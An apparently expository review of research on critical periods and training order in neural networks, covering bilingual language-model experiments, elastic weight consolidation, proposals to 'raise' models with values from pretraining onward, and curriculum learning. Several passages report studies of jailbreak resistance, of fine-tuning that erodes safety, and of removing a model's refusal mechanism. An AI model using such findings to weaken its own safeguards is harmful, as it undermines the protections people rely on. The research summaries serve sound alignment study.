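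According to experiential accounts, learning itself reduces plasticity. Andrew Ellis and Matthew Lambon Ralph argued in 2000 that the units of an untrained network have intermediate activity levels, where an error changes the weights a lot. As the network learns its first task, training pushes the activity towards the extremes, where the same error changes the weights very little. If a unit's activity $a$ follows the logistic function, its sensitivity is $a(1-a)$, which is about 25 times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.5.

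Most researchers allow for both innate and experiential causes. Constantinescu and colleagues set out a strong version of each theory because they can test those with a model. The strong innate claim is that critical period effects require inborn constraints on learning, so one general-purpose learner that showed the effects without them would refute it. The strong experiential claim is that every successful learner will show the effects, so one successful learner that didn't show them would refute it.

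### Training models on two languages

To look for such counterexamples, Constantinescu and colleagues trained two kinds of language model from scratch. GPT-2, with 137 million weights, predicts the next token, while RoBERTa, with 125 million, fills in tokens that the researchers have hidden. The models learned English together with either German or Finnish, which is unrelated to English. Each language had 600 million tokens of film subtitles, books and Wikipedia articles. The researchers varied when the second language began, using five schedules. With German as the first language and six epochs of training per language, they were:

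| Schedule | Training | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | English for 6 epochs, then different English text for 6 | Someone who knows one language |
| Interleaved | German and English alternating for 6 epochs | A bilingual from birth |
| Sequential | German for 6 epochs, then English for 6 | An emigrant who stops using German |
| Sequential-interleaved | German for 6 epochs, then both alternating for 6 | An emigrant who keeps using German |
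| Sequential-EWC | As sequential, but with a penalty on changing important weights once English starts | An emigrant whose plasticity has fallen |

They tested the models' English in three ways. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". GLUE measures language understanding after fine-tuning.

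After six epochs per language, the sequential models, which started English late, were slightly better at it than the interleaved models, which had learned it from the start. After 48 epochs per language, the two schedules gave nearly the same result. In people, by contrast, early starters do better.

Both groups did worse than the monolingual models. Constantinescu and colleagues consider this another difference from humans, arguing that early bilinguals resemble monolinguals. But Hartshorne and colleagues found that even people who were bilingual from birth scored a little below monolinguals, so the models may resemble humans in this respect.

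To study forgetting, the researchers made English the first language instead of the second. The models quickly lost almost all of their English once training switched to German or Finnish, unless they continued to receive some English. Adult emigrants keep their first language without such continued exposure, unless talking to themselves counts as exposure. Longer training on the first language did not prevent forgetting, since models trained on German or Finnish for 48 epochs also lost much of it after the switch to English.

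These two results may be connected, since a sequential model can give all its capacity to English as it loses its German, while an interleaved model has to retain both. The sequential-interleaved schedule, which continues exposure to the first language, is closer to the life of most emigrants. Compared with the plain sequential schedule, it made GPT-2 worse at English and RoBERTa better.

The choice of first language made little difference. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2 and 100 million tokens per language, Constantinescu and colleagues trained models on one of ten natural languages or the programming language Java before English. Starting with a language related to English led to slightly better perplexity, but BLiMP scores varied with no clear pattern. Models that started with Java scored higher on BLiMP than models that started with most of the natural languages.

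### Elastic weight consolidation

Constantinescu and colleagues then tried to create a critical period on purpose. They used elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017 to reduce catastrophic forgetting. When the second language begins, EWC adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{2}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

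$\mathcal{L}_2$ is the ordinary loss on the second language, $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $\theta_i^*$ is its value when training on the first language ended. $F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how much the model's performance in the first language depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 20, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss if its Fisher information is 0.5, but only 0.0002 if it is 0.001. The model can still change, but mainly in weights that have little effect on its performance in the first language.

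With the penalty, the models kept a good part of their first language and learned the second much less well, so one change produced both human effects. The retention was expected, because Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed EWC for that purpose. The damage to the second language is more informative, because it shows how much the two languages compete for the same weights. Keeping the first language at a monolingual level raised the loss on the second by about 1.5, which makes the typical probability of the correct token about 4.5 times lower. Training for longer didn't help, because the penalty limited how well the models could learn the second language, not just how fast.

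The analogy with people is loose. Constantinescu and colleagues chose the value of $\lambda$ that left the two languages about equal, and they did not compare the models' grammar with that of human late learners. They also switched the penalty on all at once, whereas a child's plasticity presumably changes gradually. A given $\lambda$ also does not correspond to a fixed amount of plasticity. Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, used the same value of 20 in a model with seven million weights and only 2,490 training sentences per language. There, the penalty reduced the movement of the important weights by about six per cent and barely changed how the model's deeper layers represented sentences. They ran each condition only once.

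### Speech models

Children learn language from sound, so Koga and colleagues repeated the experiment with HuBERT, a model that learns from recordings without transcripts. They used speech addressed to young children in English, Japanese and French, with 82 to 107 hours per language. They saved ten checkpoints during training on the first language, from step 5,000 to step 120,000, and trained each for another 120,000 steps on the second. They tested the models only in English, with a sound-matching task. Given "dig", "dog" and another speaker's "dig", the model's internal states for the two versions of "dig" should be the most alike.

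The models again showed neither human effect. Those that started English later generally did as well at it as those that started earlier, or better. When English came first, the models that trained on it longest tended to lose the most afterwards, while those that switched early even got better at English sounds during their Japanese or French training. They had little English to lose, and practice in any language seems to help with telling sounds apart. The method may have favoured late starters. HuBERT learns by predicting labels, and the labels for the second language came from the model trained on the first. More training on the first language probably meant better labels, which could hide some loss of plasticity.

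Plantinga and colleagues got a more human-like result by looking for traces of a lost language. They trained speech recognisers on one language and switched them to another early in training, like a child who is adopted abroad. In models switched from German to French, accuracy on German fell within 4,000 updates to 25.9 per cent, about the same as the 25.4 per cent for shuffled audio. Their French became as good as that of models trained only on French. But when retrained on German, they reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14 per cent fewer steps than the French-only models. They were also 13 per cent faster than models that had started with English, so earlier training on just any other language does not explain the advantage. It depended mostly on the earliest layers, which process sound before the model distinguishes speech sounds.

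Plantinga and colleagues conclude that experience should be the default explanation of critical period effects, and that anyone proposing a biological account must show what maturation adds. This conclusion is reasonable for adoptees, since a model with no maturation reproduced both the loss and the faster relearning. But experience alone does not explain why adults keep their first language. In three of four language pairs, the trace left by early exposure was strongest after roughly 5,000 to 6,700 updates, and slowly weakened with longer exposure.

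### What the results rule out

Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that their results refute the strong experiential claim, because their models learned one language and could still learn another. A defender of the claim could reply that the models had not learned the first language well enough. The bilingual GPT-2 models chose the grammatical sentence in 75 per cent of the BLiMP pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and people agree with the benchmark's answers 89 per cent of the time.

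The learning rate is a more serious problem. Constantinescu and colleagues let it decline during the first language and restarted it for the second, as is standard in fine-tuning. A similar reset removed most of the damage in Pawlak's experiments with blurred images, so it may have hidden a critical period in the language models. The speech recognisers are some evidence against this. They learned French fully, and a reset can't explain that because their learning rate had not declined. But they switched languages early, and a proper test would switch late without resetting the learning rate.

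A model's size also seems to affect whether it loses plasticity. Older, much smaller networks did become less able to learn, and Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that their own models had spare capacity. The plasticity loss that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured fits this explanation, since it came later in larger models. In a model with 83 million weights, it began after about 280 billion tokens, while the longest first-language training in the bilingual experiments was about 29 billion. Training can evidently make a language model less plastic, but at this size it seems to take around ten times as much training as Constantinescu and colleagues used.

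The strong innate claim remains possible but has only weak support. Some learners without a biological timetable keep their plasticity, but people could still lose theirs through experience. The disputed cutoff age matters because if learning speed holds steady until 17 or 18, then gradual interference from the first language, puberty and early-childhood synaptic pruning are all poor explanations for the later decline. If learning speed declines steadily instead, gradual interference becomes plausible again.

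The models' training also differed from a childhood in scale, since they went through about 400 million words of English at least six times, whereas a three-year-old has heard roughly 24 million. Constantinescu and colleagues tested grammar only in English, because tests in other languages are not comparable, so their results don't show how much German or Finnish grammar the models lost.

None of these experiments covers people who learn their first language late, though they may be the most informative group. If learning a first language is what makes later language learning harder, a deaf child who has not yet had one should still learn easily. Constantinescu and colleagues left this case out because a model would first need experience of something other than language. Their closest match is the models trained first on Java code, which learned English grammar about as well as the other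 models.

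## Do values taught early in training last longer?

Developers usually teach a language model its values last. Pretraining gives the model its knowledge and skills, and fine-tuning then trains it to be honest and helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. This late training is rather easy to bypass with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into doing what it would normally refuse. Further fine-tuning can also easily weaken it, even unintentionally.

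Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, blame the order of training. Values added at the end, they argue, are a thin coating on a model whose habits have already formed. They propose to "raise" a model instead, with its values present from the first token. Their plan is to have existing language models rewrite the training text in four ways:

- **First-person data.** Current models learn from a vast number of authors and can imitate any of them. Aydin and colleagues would present everything as the experience of a single narrator. Before the opening of *Moby Dick*, for example, the narrator would mention sitting down to read it.
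- **Lived experience.** The narrator would meet facts in a setting that gives them moral weight. A kind grandfather might explain forestry, and with it the duty to care for a forest.
- **Social life.** The narrator would take part in scripted conversations as a pupil, a friend or a member of a family.
- **Ordered lessons.** Simple definitions of honesty would come first, then historical cases of corruption, and finally hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.

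Aydin and colleagues rely heavily on comparisons with childhood to argue for these changes. They write that a child learns to count before studying advanced mathematics, needs a stable environment to mature, and can become a decent person without being able to recite any rules. They also suggest that models have something like a critical period, and that the window for deep alignment "may already have closed" by the time fine-tuning begins. In a footnote they accept that such comparisons are risky, but point out that humans are the only generally intelligent organisms anyone has experience raising. They report no experiments and describe their essay as food for thought.

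Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, trace the proposal back to Turing's child machine and see a gap in it, because nobody can inspect values that a model absorbs from stories. They would add a list of ranked rules that a program can check. If an attacker asks where someone is hiding, for example, the program recommends lying, because protection of life has priority 100 on the list and truthfulness has 50. But the program relies on a correct description of the situation, and if the description omits that the truth would endanger a life, it will recommend the truth.

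### Upbringing and evolved drives

The main objection to raising a machine like a child is older than today's language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Detached Lever Fallacy* is named after a television story about a spaceship that can pass through asteroids. A rival captain takes the control lever from the ship's bridge and fits it to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery it controlled.

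Yudkowsky argues that a loving upbringing makes a child kind by triggering a response that evolution built. He compares the child to an animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather. The cold seems to produce the coat, but the animal must have inherited a way to sense cold and a connection from that sense to fur growth. Growing a coat only when it is needed therefore takes more inherited complexity than always growing one. A child who returns kindness for kindness has also inherited a conditional response, and Yudkowsky argues that kind treatment would not trigger kindness in a program that lacked one.

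Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, agrees in *Two paths forward*, last revised in January 2026. People have occasionally raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in human families, with affection and firm rules, and some of the animalsinflicted terrible injuries. Byrnes thinks good values require both the right social instincts and the right experience, so engineers would first have to work out how the human instincts operate and build them in.

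Byrnes doubts that a machine's childhood would permanently determine its character, even if the machine had the right instincts. Children who move to a distant city as adults often drop habits their parents worked hard to teach them, and a machine that kept learning could do the same. He still thinks childhood could matter, because people from very different cultures keep different ideas of a good life, and because a machine might do something irreversible before later experience changed it.

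In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes also endorses the view that, abuse and neglect aside, how parents raise a child has little effect on personality. This view is about personality rather than moral beliefs, but if it is right, the human example supports model raising less than Aydin and colleagues suppose.

The objection defeats the argument from childhood because, in Hesse's terms, the known difference between a child and a network affects the connection that the inference needs. The training text can still influence a model's behaviour, since a language model learns to predict text and needs no social instincts to do that. If honest remarks regularly follow a certain marker in its training data, the model will give honest remarks a higher probability after that marker. Viteri goes further in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, arguing that for a sufficiently capable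 AI, the data and the training procedure matter more than the architecture. Model raising could therefore work for reasons unrelated to childhood.

A version of the objection applies to language models too. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, warns that an AI can imitate a trait without having it, just as it can imitate a drunk person without becoming drunk. Aydin and colleagues leave open whether a raised model would be a real person or only a stable simulation of one. Tests of behaviour can show how stable the simulation is, but not whether the model is a real person.

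### Three meanings of "early"

People who say that values should come early may be making any of three claims:

- **Early exposure.** A lesson has more effect near the start of training than the same lesson would have later.
- **Longer exposure.** A lesson has more effect if it continues through more of the training, or if there is more of it.
- **A closing window.** After a certain point, the lesson no longer works, however much of it the model receives.

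Model training would have something like a critical period only if a model that started a lesson too late could never catch up. When researchers introduce a lesson at the beginning of training and continue it to the end, the model gets the lesson both earlier and for longer than it would with a late start. Either difference could explain a better result, and the result would not show that the disadvantage of starting late is permanent.

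### Adding reflections to pretraining

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested part of the model-raising proposal in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. Three of them, including Aydin, had also written the original essay. The team used a classifier to grade how harmful each document was in a set of about 500 million documents (500 billion tokens). They then selected all the harmful documents and an equal quantity of harmless text, together about a tenth of the documents.

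Another language model read each selected document up to a random point and wrote a first-person reflection to insert there. The reflection judged the preceding text by a constitution, a written list of values. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55 per cent to the training data. A special marker preceded each reflection and later also introduced the assistant's replies in conversation.

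Minder and colleagues trained five models with three billion weights each. The "early" model received the reflections throughout pretraining. The "late" model received them only in midtraining, when the researchers repeated all the selected documents with the reflections added. The late model learned only from the reflections and not from the repeated documents, so both models trained on exactly the same tokens. Another model received the reflections at both times, and two received none. The researchers then fine-tuned all five on the same 300,000 conversations, with answers written to fit the constitution.

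The researchers tested whether the models could pick the one answer out of four that complied with the constitution. They also used moral dilemmas that were not used in training. In one, an AI finds that someone has faked the results of a trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report the fraud or hide it so that patients can still get the drug. Finally, they tried to jailbreak the models with eight sets of attacks.

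The early model did better on the constitution and chose the risky option in the dilemmas less often. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest there, while the late model and the models without reflections put learning and creativity first. But the late model resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the early one. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the habit of refusing.

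They had also run the experiment on a smaller scale, and the early model's lead on the harder tests grew with size:

| Test | 1.7 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion weights, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices in dilemmas | Early ahead by about 4 points | Early ahead by 19 points |
| Hard questions about the constitution | Early ahead by about 7 points | Early ahead by 14 points |
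| Resisting jailbreaks | Late equal or slightly ahead | Late equal or slightly ahead |

This is an encouraging sign that the method will work on much larger models, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger models were also trained on five times as much data, so the growth could come from the data, the number of weights or both. The researchers had to compare the probabilities the models gave each option, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely.

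Matching the tokens rules out the simplest explanation, that the early model did better because it trained on more reflections. But its reflections continued to the end of pretraining, so the experiment shows only that spreading reflections over the whole of pretraining works better for values than packing the same reflections into the last phase. Testing whether the beginning matters would require training a model with reflections only in, say, the first half.

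The learning rate also complicates the comparison because it falls during midtraining, so the late model generally learned from its reflections in smaller steps. Minder and colleagues mention that the timing effects they found might resemble critical periods in vision, but they did not try the reset that removed most of the damage in Pawlak's experiments.

### What the early lessons depend on

The benefit of the early lessons depended on the fine-tuning that followed. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the early model on the original answers to the same prompts, instead of answers written to fit the constitution, its advantage in the dilemmas largely disappeared. They conclude that fine-tuning must connect the assistant to the character the model learned from the reflections, a step they call persona binding.

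Another test shows that some of what a model learns about the constitution in pretraining does carry over. The researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited one article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts that should elicit it. Across five articles, the early model still cited the missing one 21 per cent as often as it did after full fine-tuning. A model without reflections in pretraining never cited it, because nothing in its training had revealed that the article existed.

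Smaller experiments give some support to using a first-person narrator. Models trained with third-person reflections or plain summaries instead followed the constitution about as well as models trained with no reflections. Minder and colleagues did not test the rest of the model-raising proposal. They kept the documents in their original order and added no simulated family or friends, so their results don't show whether ordered lessons or a social upbringing would help.

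### Do the values survive further training?

To test how well the values lasted, Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. All of the models then did worse on the constitution and the dilemmas, but the early model stayed ahead. Resistance to jailbreaks fell sharply whether the reflections had come early or late. On one set of direct harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, depending on the model.

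A model can keep its lead without forgetting more slowly. Suppose a model taught values early falls from 80 to 70 points after chemistry training, and one taught them late falls from 65 to 55. Both lose 10 points, so the early model stays 15 points ahead. It would still be the better model after that training, but its values would not have lasted any longer. The researchers also had to change their scoring for these tests because the models could no longer answer with a single letter after the chemistry training, which makes it hard to compare each model's losses.

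They also removed the pattern of internal activity that produces refusals. Every model became easy to jailbreak, but the early model still did best on values. Its values evidently don't depend only on the refusal mechanism.

Developers can protect values by repeating the original examples later in training, whether or not there is an early window for teaching them. When Minder and colleagues mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training, jailbreak success fell back to about 2 per cent and the models recovered most of their performance on values. This remedy was simpler and worked better than early teaching alone. Developers also don't have to choose between early and later teaching, because the model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and again in midtraining combined the early model's values with better resistance to jailbreaks.

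### When should safety data start?

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data at the beginning, after 20 per cent of the tokens or after 60 per cent. Until then, the models saw only safe text. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

The safety data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In some runs the researchers also scattered a warning tag through harmful text. The tag allows a way of generating answers called SafeBeam, which drops any draft that the model seems likely to follow with the tag.

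The best starting point depended on how they used and tested the models:

| Test | Safest starting point |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, ordinary generation | 20 or 60 per cent |
| Before fine-tuning, SafeBeam | The beginning |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics, ordinary generation | About 20 per cent |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics, SafeBeam | The beginning |
| Jailbreaks tailored to each model, SafeBeam | 20 or 60 per cent |

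The starting point made no noticeable difference for tailored jailbreaks with ordinary generation. Before fine-tuning, the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe under ordinary generation, so shielding it from unsafe text had not made it safer.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn safety lessons, whereas a warning tag becomes more reliable the longer the model trains with it. They compare waiting to human upbringing, in which people usually learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars and tragedies. Aydin and colleagues also used childhood as a comparison, but to argue for starting at once. Because the analogy can support either choice, it doesn't help a developer decide when to start.

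Minder and colleagues cite these results as showing that earlier safety measures produce more robust models, but that was true in only some of the tests.

The design also can't separate timing from quantity. The model given safety data from the start had it for all 600 billion tokens of training, the one given it from 20 per cent of the way through for 480 billion, and the one given it from 60 per cent for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter beyond quantity because more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. That could also happen if safety data helped up to a point and then did harm, in which case an intermediate start could work best even if timing had no effect.

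### Mixing later lessons into pretraining

The best evidence that early exposure helps models retain what they learn concerns skills rather than values. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on general web text, trained them on a speciality such as music, and then fine-tuned them on something else, such as chemistry, to see how much of the speciality they forgot. In some runs, they also mixed part or all of the speciality data into pretraining.

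Their main models had 135 million weights and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. The music collections contained 30, 150 or 300 million tokens, at most about 3 per cent of that. After the music course, models with and without the early music predicted music about equally well, so a test at that point would have missed the benefit of early exposure. The benefit appeared only after the chemistry course, when models pretrained on more music had forgotten less of it.

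In that experiment, the models given music data in pretraining had also trained on more of it in total. Feng and colleagues therefore ran another in which every model trained on each piece of music data exactly once, either in pretraining or in the music course. Saving all of it for the course gave the best results immediately after the course. But after the later chemistry course, models retained the most when the music data had been split between pretraining and the music course.

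Because this design controls for quantity, it is the clearest evidence here that early exposure has an effect. But it doesn't show why the early data helps. In pretraining, the music was scattered among general text, while in the later course it came by itself. A model might retain it better because it came early or because it was mixed with other text. Mixing some of the music in near the end of pretraining would help to tell which.

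The researchers found a similar benefit when they taught the models instruction-following instead of music, and when they used models with one billion weights. They tested only ordinary fine-tuning, not training with rewards.

### Why early data might be harder to erase

Feng and colleagues explain the benefit with a two-layer linear network, closely related to the one Kleinman and colleagues used to study critical periods. Some of the features it can learn are useful for all three tasks. Changing others to improve the network's performance on music makes it worse at chemistry. A third group is useful only for music.

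For a single pathway with two layers, and with the constant for overall speed left out, Kleinman and colleagues' equation for the strength $a$ of a feature becomes

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

where $s$ is the strength that the data call for. If $a$ is zero, it stays at zero whatever the value of $s$. A network that has met no music in pretraining has no music features to build on. During the music course, it can improve only by altering features that other tasks also use, and the chemistry course then alters them again. A network that met some music earlier has begun to form separate music features. Chemistry text doesn't activate them, so the chemistry course leaves them alone.

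A small amount of music in the pretraining data can be enough for a network to learn a feature specific to music. If the feature has strength $\beta$ in the music data, and music makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of pretraining, the feature's effective strength in pretraining is $\alpha\beta$. With $\beta$ at 20 and $\alpha$ at 2 per cent, that is 0.4. Networks like this learn strong features first, so they learn this one only if 0.4 is strong enough for them to do so before pretraining ends.

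Under this explanation, a missing feature can never form later only if its strength is exactly zero. With $s$ at 1, a feature that starts at 0.001 takes about three times as long to reach half strength as one that starts at 0.1, but it then catches up. A late learner whose feature starts weak therefore needs more training, which is a disadvantage but not a critical period.

The protection may also be weaker for values than for music. Music features survive a chemistry course because learning chemistry doesn't involve them. Honesty and caution bear on almost any conversation, so later training is more likely to change the features they depend on. Minder and colleagues saw a decline in every model after the chemistry course, which shows that later training can still weaken early values.

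### How to test for a closing window

None of these experiments can show that a window closes. To test for that, researchers could give several models the same block of lessons, mixed with other text in the same proportion, at different points in pretraining. Achille and colleagues varied the timing of their block of blurred images in this way. All the models would need the same learning rate during the block. They would also need the same amount of training after it, so that later lessons did not have the advantage of being more recent.

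If the later blocks had less effect, the researchers would then have to give the late models extra lessons. If a late model caught up after twice as many, that would show that later teaching takes more lessons to have the same effect. There would be evidence that a window had closed only if the late model levelled off below the early one, however many lessons it received.

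## Does teaching in a child's order help a model learn?

The plan for "raising" a model included lessons in order of difficulty, but the experiment that followed did not test that order. Researchers have tested easy-first teaching on other material, such as grammar and vision, since the early 1990s.

### Elman's networks

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language. Verbs had to agree with their subjects, and sentences could contain relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" rather than "sees", the network has to keep track of the plural subject "boys" while it processes "who chase dogs". Elman used a simple recurrent network, which takes in one word at a time and has a memory because its internal state is fed back in with the next word.

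The network failed when it trained on the full language from the start. It sometimes made a verb agree with a distant subject, yet made agreement mistakes between adjacent words, such as "girl chase". Elman then divided the training into five phases. In each phase, the network went through 10,000 new sentences five times.

| Phase | Simple sentences | Sentences with relative clauses |
|---|---|---|
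| 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 5 | 0 | 10,000 |

This time the network learned the language and could handle new sentences. Its predictions scored 0.852 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the true word probabilities.

Elman pointed out that children hear complicated sentences from the beginning rather than in a later phase. But their memory and attention span grow. So in a second experiment, Elman used the full language throughout and limited the network's memory, at first by wiping it after every three or four words. In later phases Elman wiped it after four or five words, then five or six, then six or seven, and finally not at all. The first phase took 12 passes through the data, compared with five in the first experiment, but the network ended up just as good.

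A network that forgets everything after three or four words can't connect a verb to a subject ten words earlier, so it can learn only from short, simple stretches. From these it learns to distinguish nouns from verbs and singular from plural. Elman argued that these early distinctions then steer the network away from the many wrong solutions that the full language seems to allow.

Networks normally have nothing like maturation, but this one did, because its memory grew on a schedule that did not depend on what it had learned.

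The result fitted the "less is more" hypothesis, which the psychologist Elissa Newport published in 1990 to explain why people who start learning a language late seldom master it. Newport suggested that the ability to learn a language declines because other mental abilities grow. In her account, a young child can hold only small pieces of language in memory and so learns the pieces and how they combine, while adults take in longer stretches whole and have more trouble breaking them down.

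*Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?* (Poletiek, Conway and colleagues, 2018) reviews the evidence from people, which is mixed. In one experiment, adults learned a modified version of American Sign Language. Those who did a second task that used up part of their memory while learning were better at using the signs in new contexts, as Newport's idea predicts. But younger children are no better than older ones at picking up patterns without instruction, and in some studies they are worse.

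### Why Rohde and Plaut got the opposite result

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, used the same network design with similar artificial languages. They trained some networks for 25 passes on a corpus in which 75 per cent of the sentences had relative clauses. Other networks started small, with five passes each at 0, 25 and 50 per cent before ten passes at 75 per cent. All the networks then had one last pass at a lower learning rate. Rohde and Plaut trained 20 networks each way on each of six grammars. Starting small did not give better results on any of the grammars, and it gave worse results overall.

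Five of the grammars restricted which words could go together based on meaning, as English does. For example, only dogs could bark, and only people could walk a dog. In some versions these restrictions also applied between a noun and its relative clause, so "who bark" after "dogs" confirmed that the subject was a dog. Such clues between a subject and its verb help the network retain information about the subject. The more often the clauses gave these clues, the greater the advantage of starting with the full language. In a longer article, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) report that limiting a network's memory also hinders learning as the language becomes more like English.

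Rohde and Plaut explain that recurrent networks start small without help, learning links between neighbouring words first and gradually extending them to more distant ones. Holding back complex sentences is therefore unnecessary and can do harm, because the network develops ways of representing simple sentences that it has to rebuild later. Saphra similarly worries that an easy start is "poison" for a larger system.

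This leaves the question of why Elman's network failed on the full language. Rohde and Plaut repeated their comparison with training settings close to Elman's, including a much higher learning rate and much smaller starting weights. Networks that started with complex sentences still did better, with an average squared error of 0.088, against 0.107 for those that started with simple ones. But with Rohde and Plaut's own settings, the error on the same kind of grammar was 0.0042, about 20 times lower. The settings evidently mattered far more than the order of the sentences, and unsuitable settings may be why Elman's network failed. However, Elman had also tried various settings and reported the same failure each time.

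Starting small did help with one unusual grammar, lowering the error from 0.105 to 0.064. Every sentence in that grammar had a relative clause, and nothing in the clause depended on the rest of the sentence, not even whether the verb was singular or plural. The network therefore had to remember the earlier part of the sentence through a clause unrelated to it. Rohde and Plaut argue that in natural languages, the words separating related parts of a sentence nearly always carry some relevant information.

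Starting small helps only if the early examples lead the network towards the right rule, and Elman also described a task where they don't. The network has to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If training initially leaves out the case where both inputs are 1, the remaining three cases also fit a simpler rule, which is to output 1 if either input is 1. The network learns the simpler rule and typically can't unlearn it when the fourth case is added.

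People may benefit from an easy start more than these networks did. Poletiek and colleagues taught people artificial grammars in which one clause can sit inside another, as in "the boy the girl loves likes the dog". The learners did better when the number of embedded clauses rose gradually than when examples came in random order. With a more complicated grammar, ordering examples by structure worked better than ordering them by length. So sentence length, though easy to compute, may not be a good measure of difficulty.

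### Difficulty scores and pacing rules

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues turned easy-first teaching into a general method in 2009 and called it curriculum learning. As Rajesh and Gupta (2023) recount in *Developmental Pretraining (DPT) for Image Classification Networks*, the method promised faster training and more robust features. To apply it, a developer needs a difficulty score, which ranks the examples, and a pacing rule, which determines how far down the ranking the model may go at each point in training. One simple pacing rule is

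$$g(t) = \min\left(1,\; 0.2 + 0.8\,\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

where $g(t)$ is the share of the examples available at step $t$, starting with the easiest, and $T$ is the step at which all of them become available.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples, $T$ is 8,000, and training lasts 10,000 steps. At each step, the program picks 100 of the available examples at random.

| Step | Examples available |
|---|---|
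| 0 | The easiest 2,000 |
| 2,000 | The easiest 4,000 |
| 4,000 | The easiest 6,000 |
| 6,000 | The easiest 8,000 |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | All 10,000 |

With this curriculum, the model trains on the easiest examples about 180 times and the hardest about 20 times, instead of about 100 times each. A curriculum therefore changes how often the model trains on each example as well as when. If the model does better, either change could be responsible. One way to find out which is to keep the pacing rule but rank the examples at random.

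*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) compares thousands of orderings of standard image collections. Easy-first training had little advantage over ordinary shuffling, and random rankings did at least as well as easy-first ones. Starting with easy images did help when training time was short, perhaps because a network with little time gets more from examples it can learn quickly. It also helped when many images had the wrong label, since mislabelled images tend to look difficult and an easy-first curriculum postpones them.

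The learning rate also falls during language model training, which reduces the effect of text that comes late. If the rate falls in a straight line from its peak to a tenth of the peak, its average over the last fifth of training is only about a fifth of its average over the first fifth. An easy-first order leaves the hardest text until then, so it could be useful and still do worse than shuffling. Comparing the two orders at a constant learning rate would help separate the effect of the order from that of the falling rate.

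### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, an annual competition called BabyLM has invited researchers to train language models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. The larger limit is about four times what a three-year-old has heard. Many entrants tried to put the text in a child's order, ranking it by sentence length, vocabulary variety or grammatical complexity. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* reports that these rankings brought no consistent improvement.

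Orderings derived from the model itself had a substantial effect. In one method, researchers order the data by how much each piece of text influences a model's predictions early in training. Two of the best models in the competition's third edition were trained to fill in hidden words. The training program continuously adjusted which words it hid, becoming less likely to hide those the model could already predict easily, so that more of the training went to words the model still predicted poorly.

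A ranking of difficulty made by people can easily be wrong for a model. For example, a long sentence of stock phrases is easier to predict word by word than a three-word sentence with an unusual name. Model-driven orderings avoid this mistake, but they have little to do with childhood, and some of their developers say they may not be psychologically plausible.

Repetition also makes the training less childlike. A child hears each conversation once, but the BabyLM models in the review typically went through their text three to ten times, so a model limited to 100 million words could train on a billion words, counting repeats. If every pass runs from easy to hard, a model that makes ten passes also returns to the easiest text nine times.

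### Speech addressed to children

The language children hear also differs from the web pages and books that models usually train on. Child-directed speech has shorter, more repetitive sentences than speech between adults. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 135 million weights entirely on conversations between children and their caregivers, using ten million words from CHILDES, a large archive of transcripts. The table compares the model with a standard BabyLM baseline. Guessing would score 50 per cent on each test.

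| Test | Dialogue model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 56.1% | 72.2% |
| Zorro (grammar, with a limited vocabulary) | 65.5% | 77.7% |
| Choosing a child's real reply over a random one | 64.3% | 58.1% |

The dialogue model was much worse at grammar and somewhat better at conversation. When Padovani and colleagues trained it further to prefer real replies to random ones, its score on replies rose to 68.4 per cent, but its BLiMP score didn't improve. Speech to children contains many questions and fragments and relatively few complete statements, so the model was trained on fewer sentences of the kind grammar tests use.

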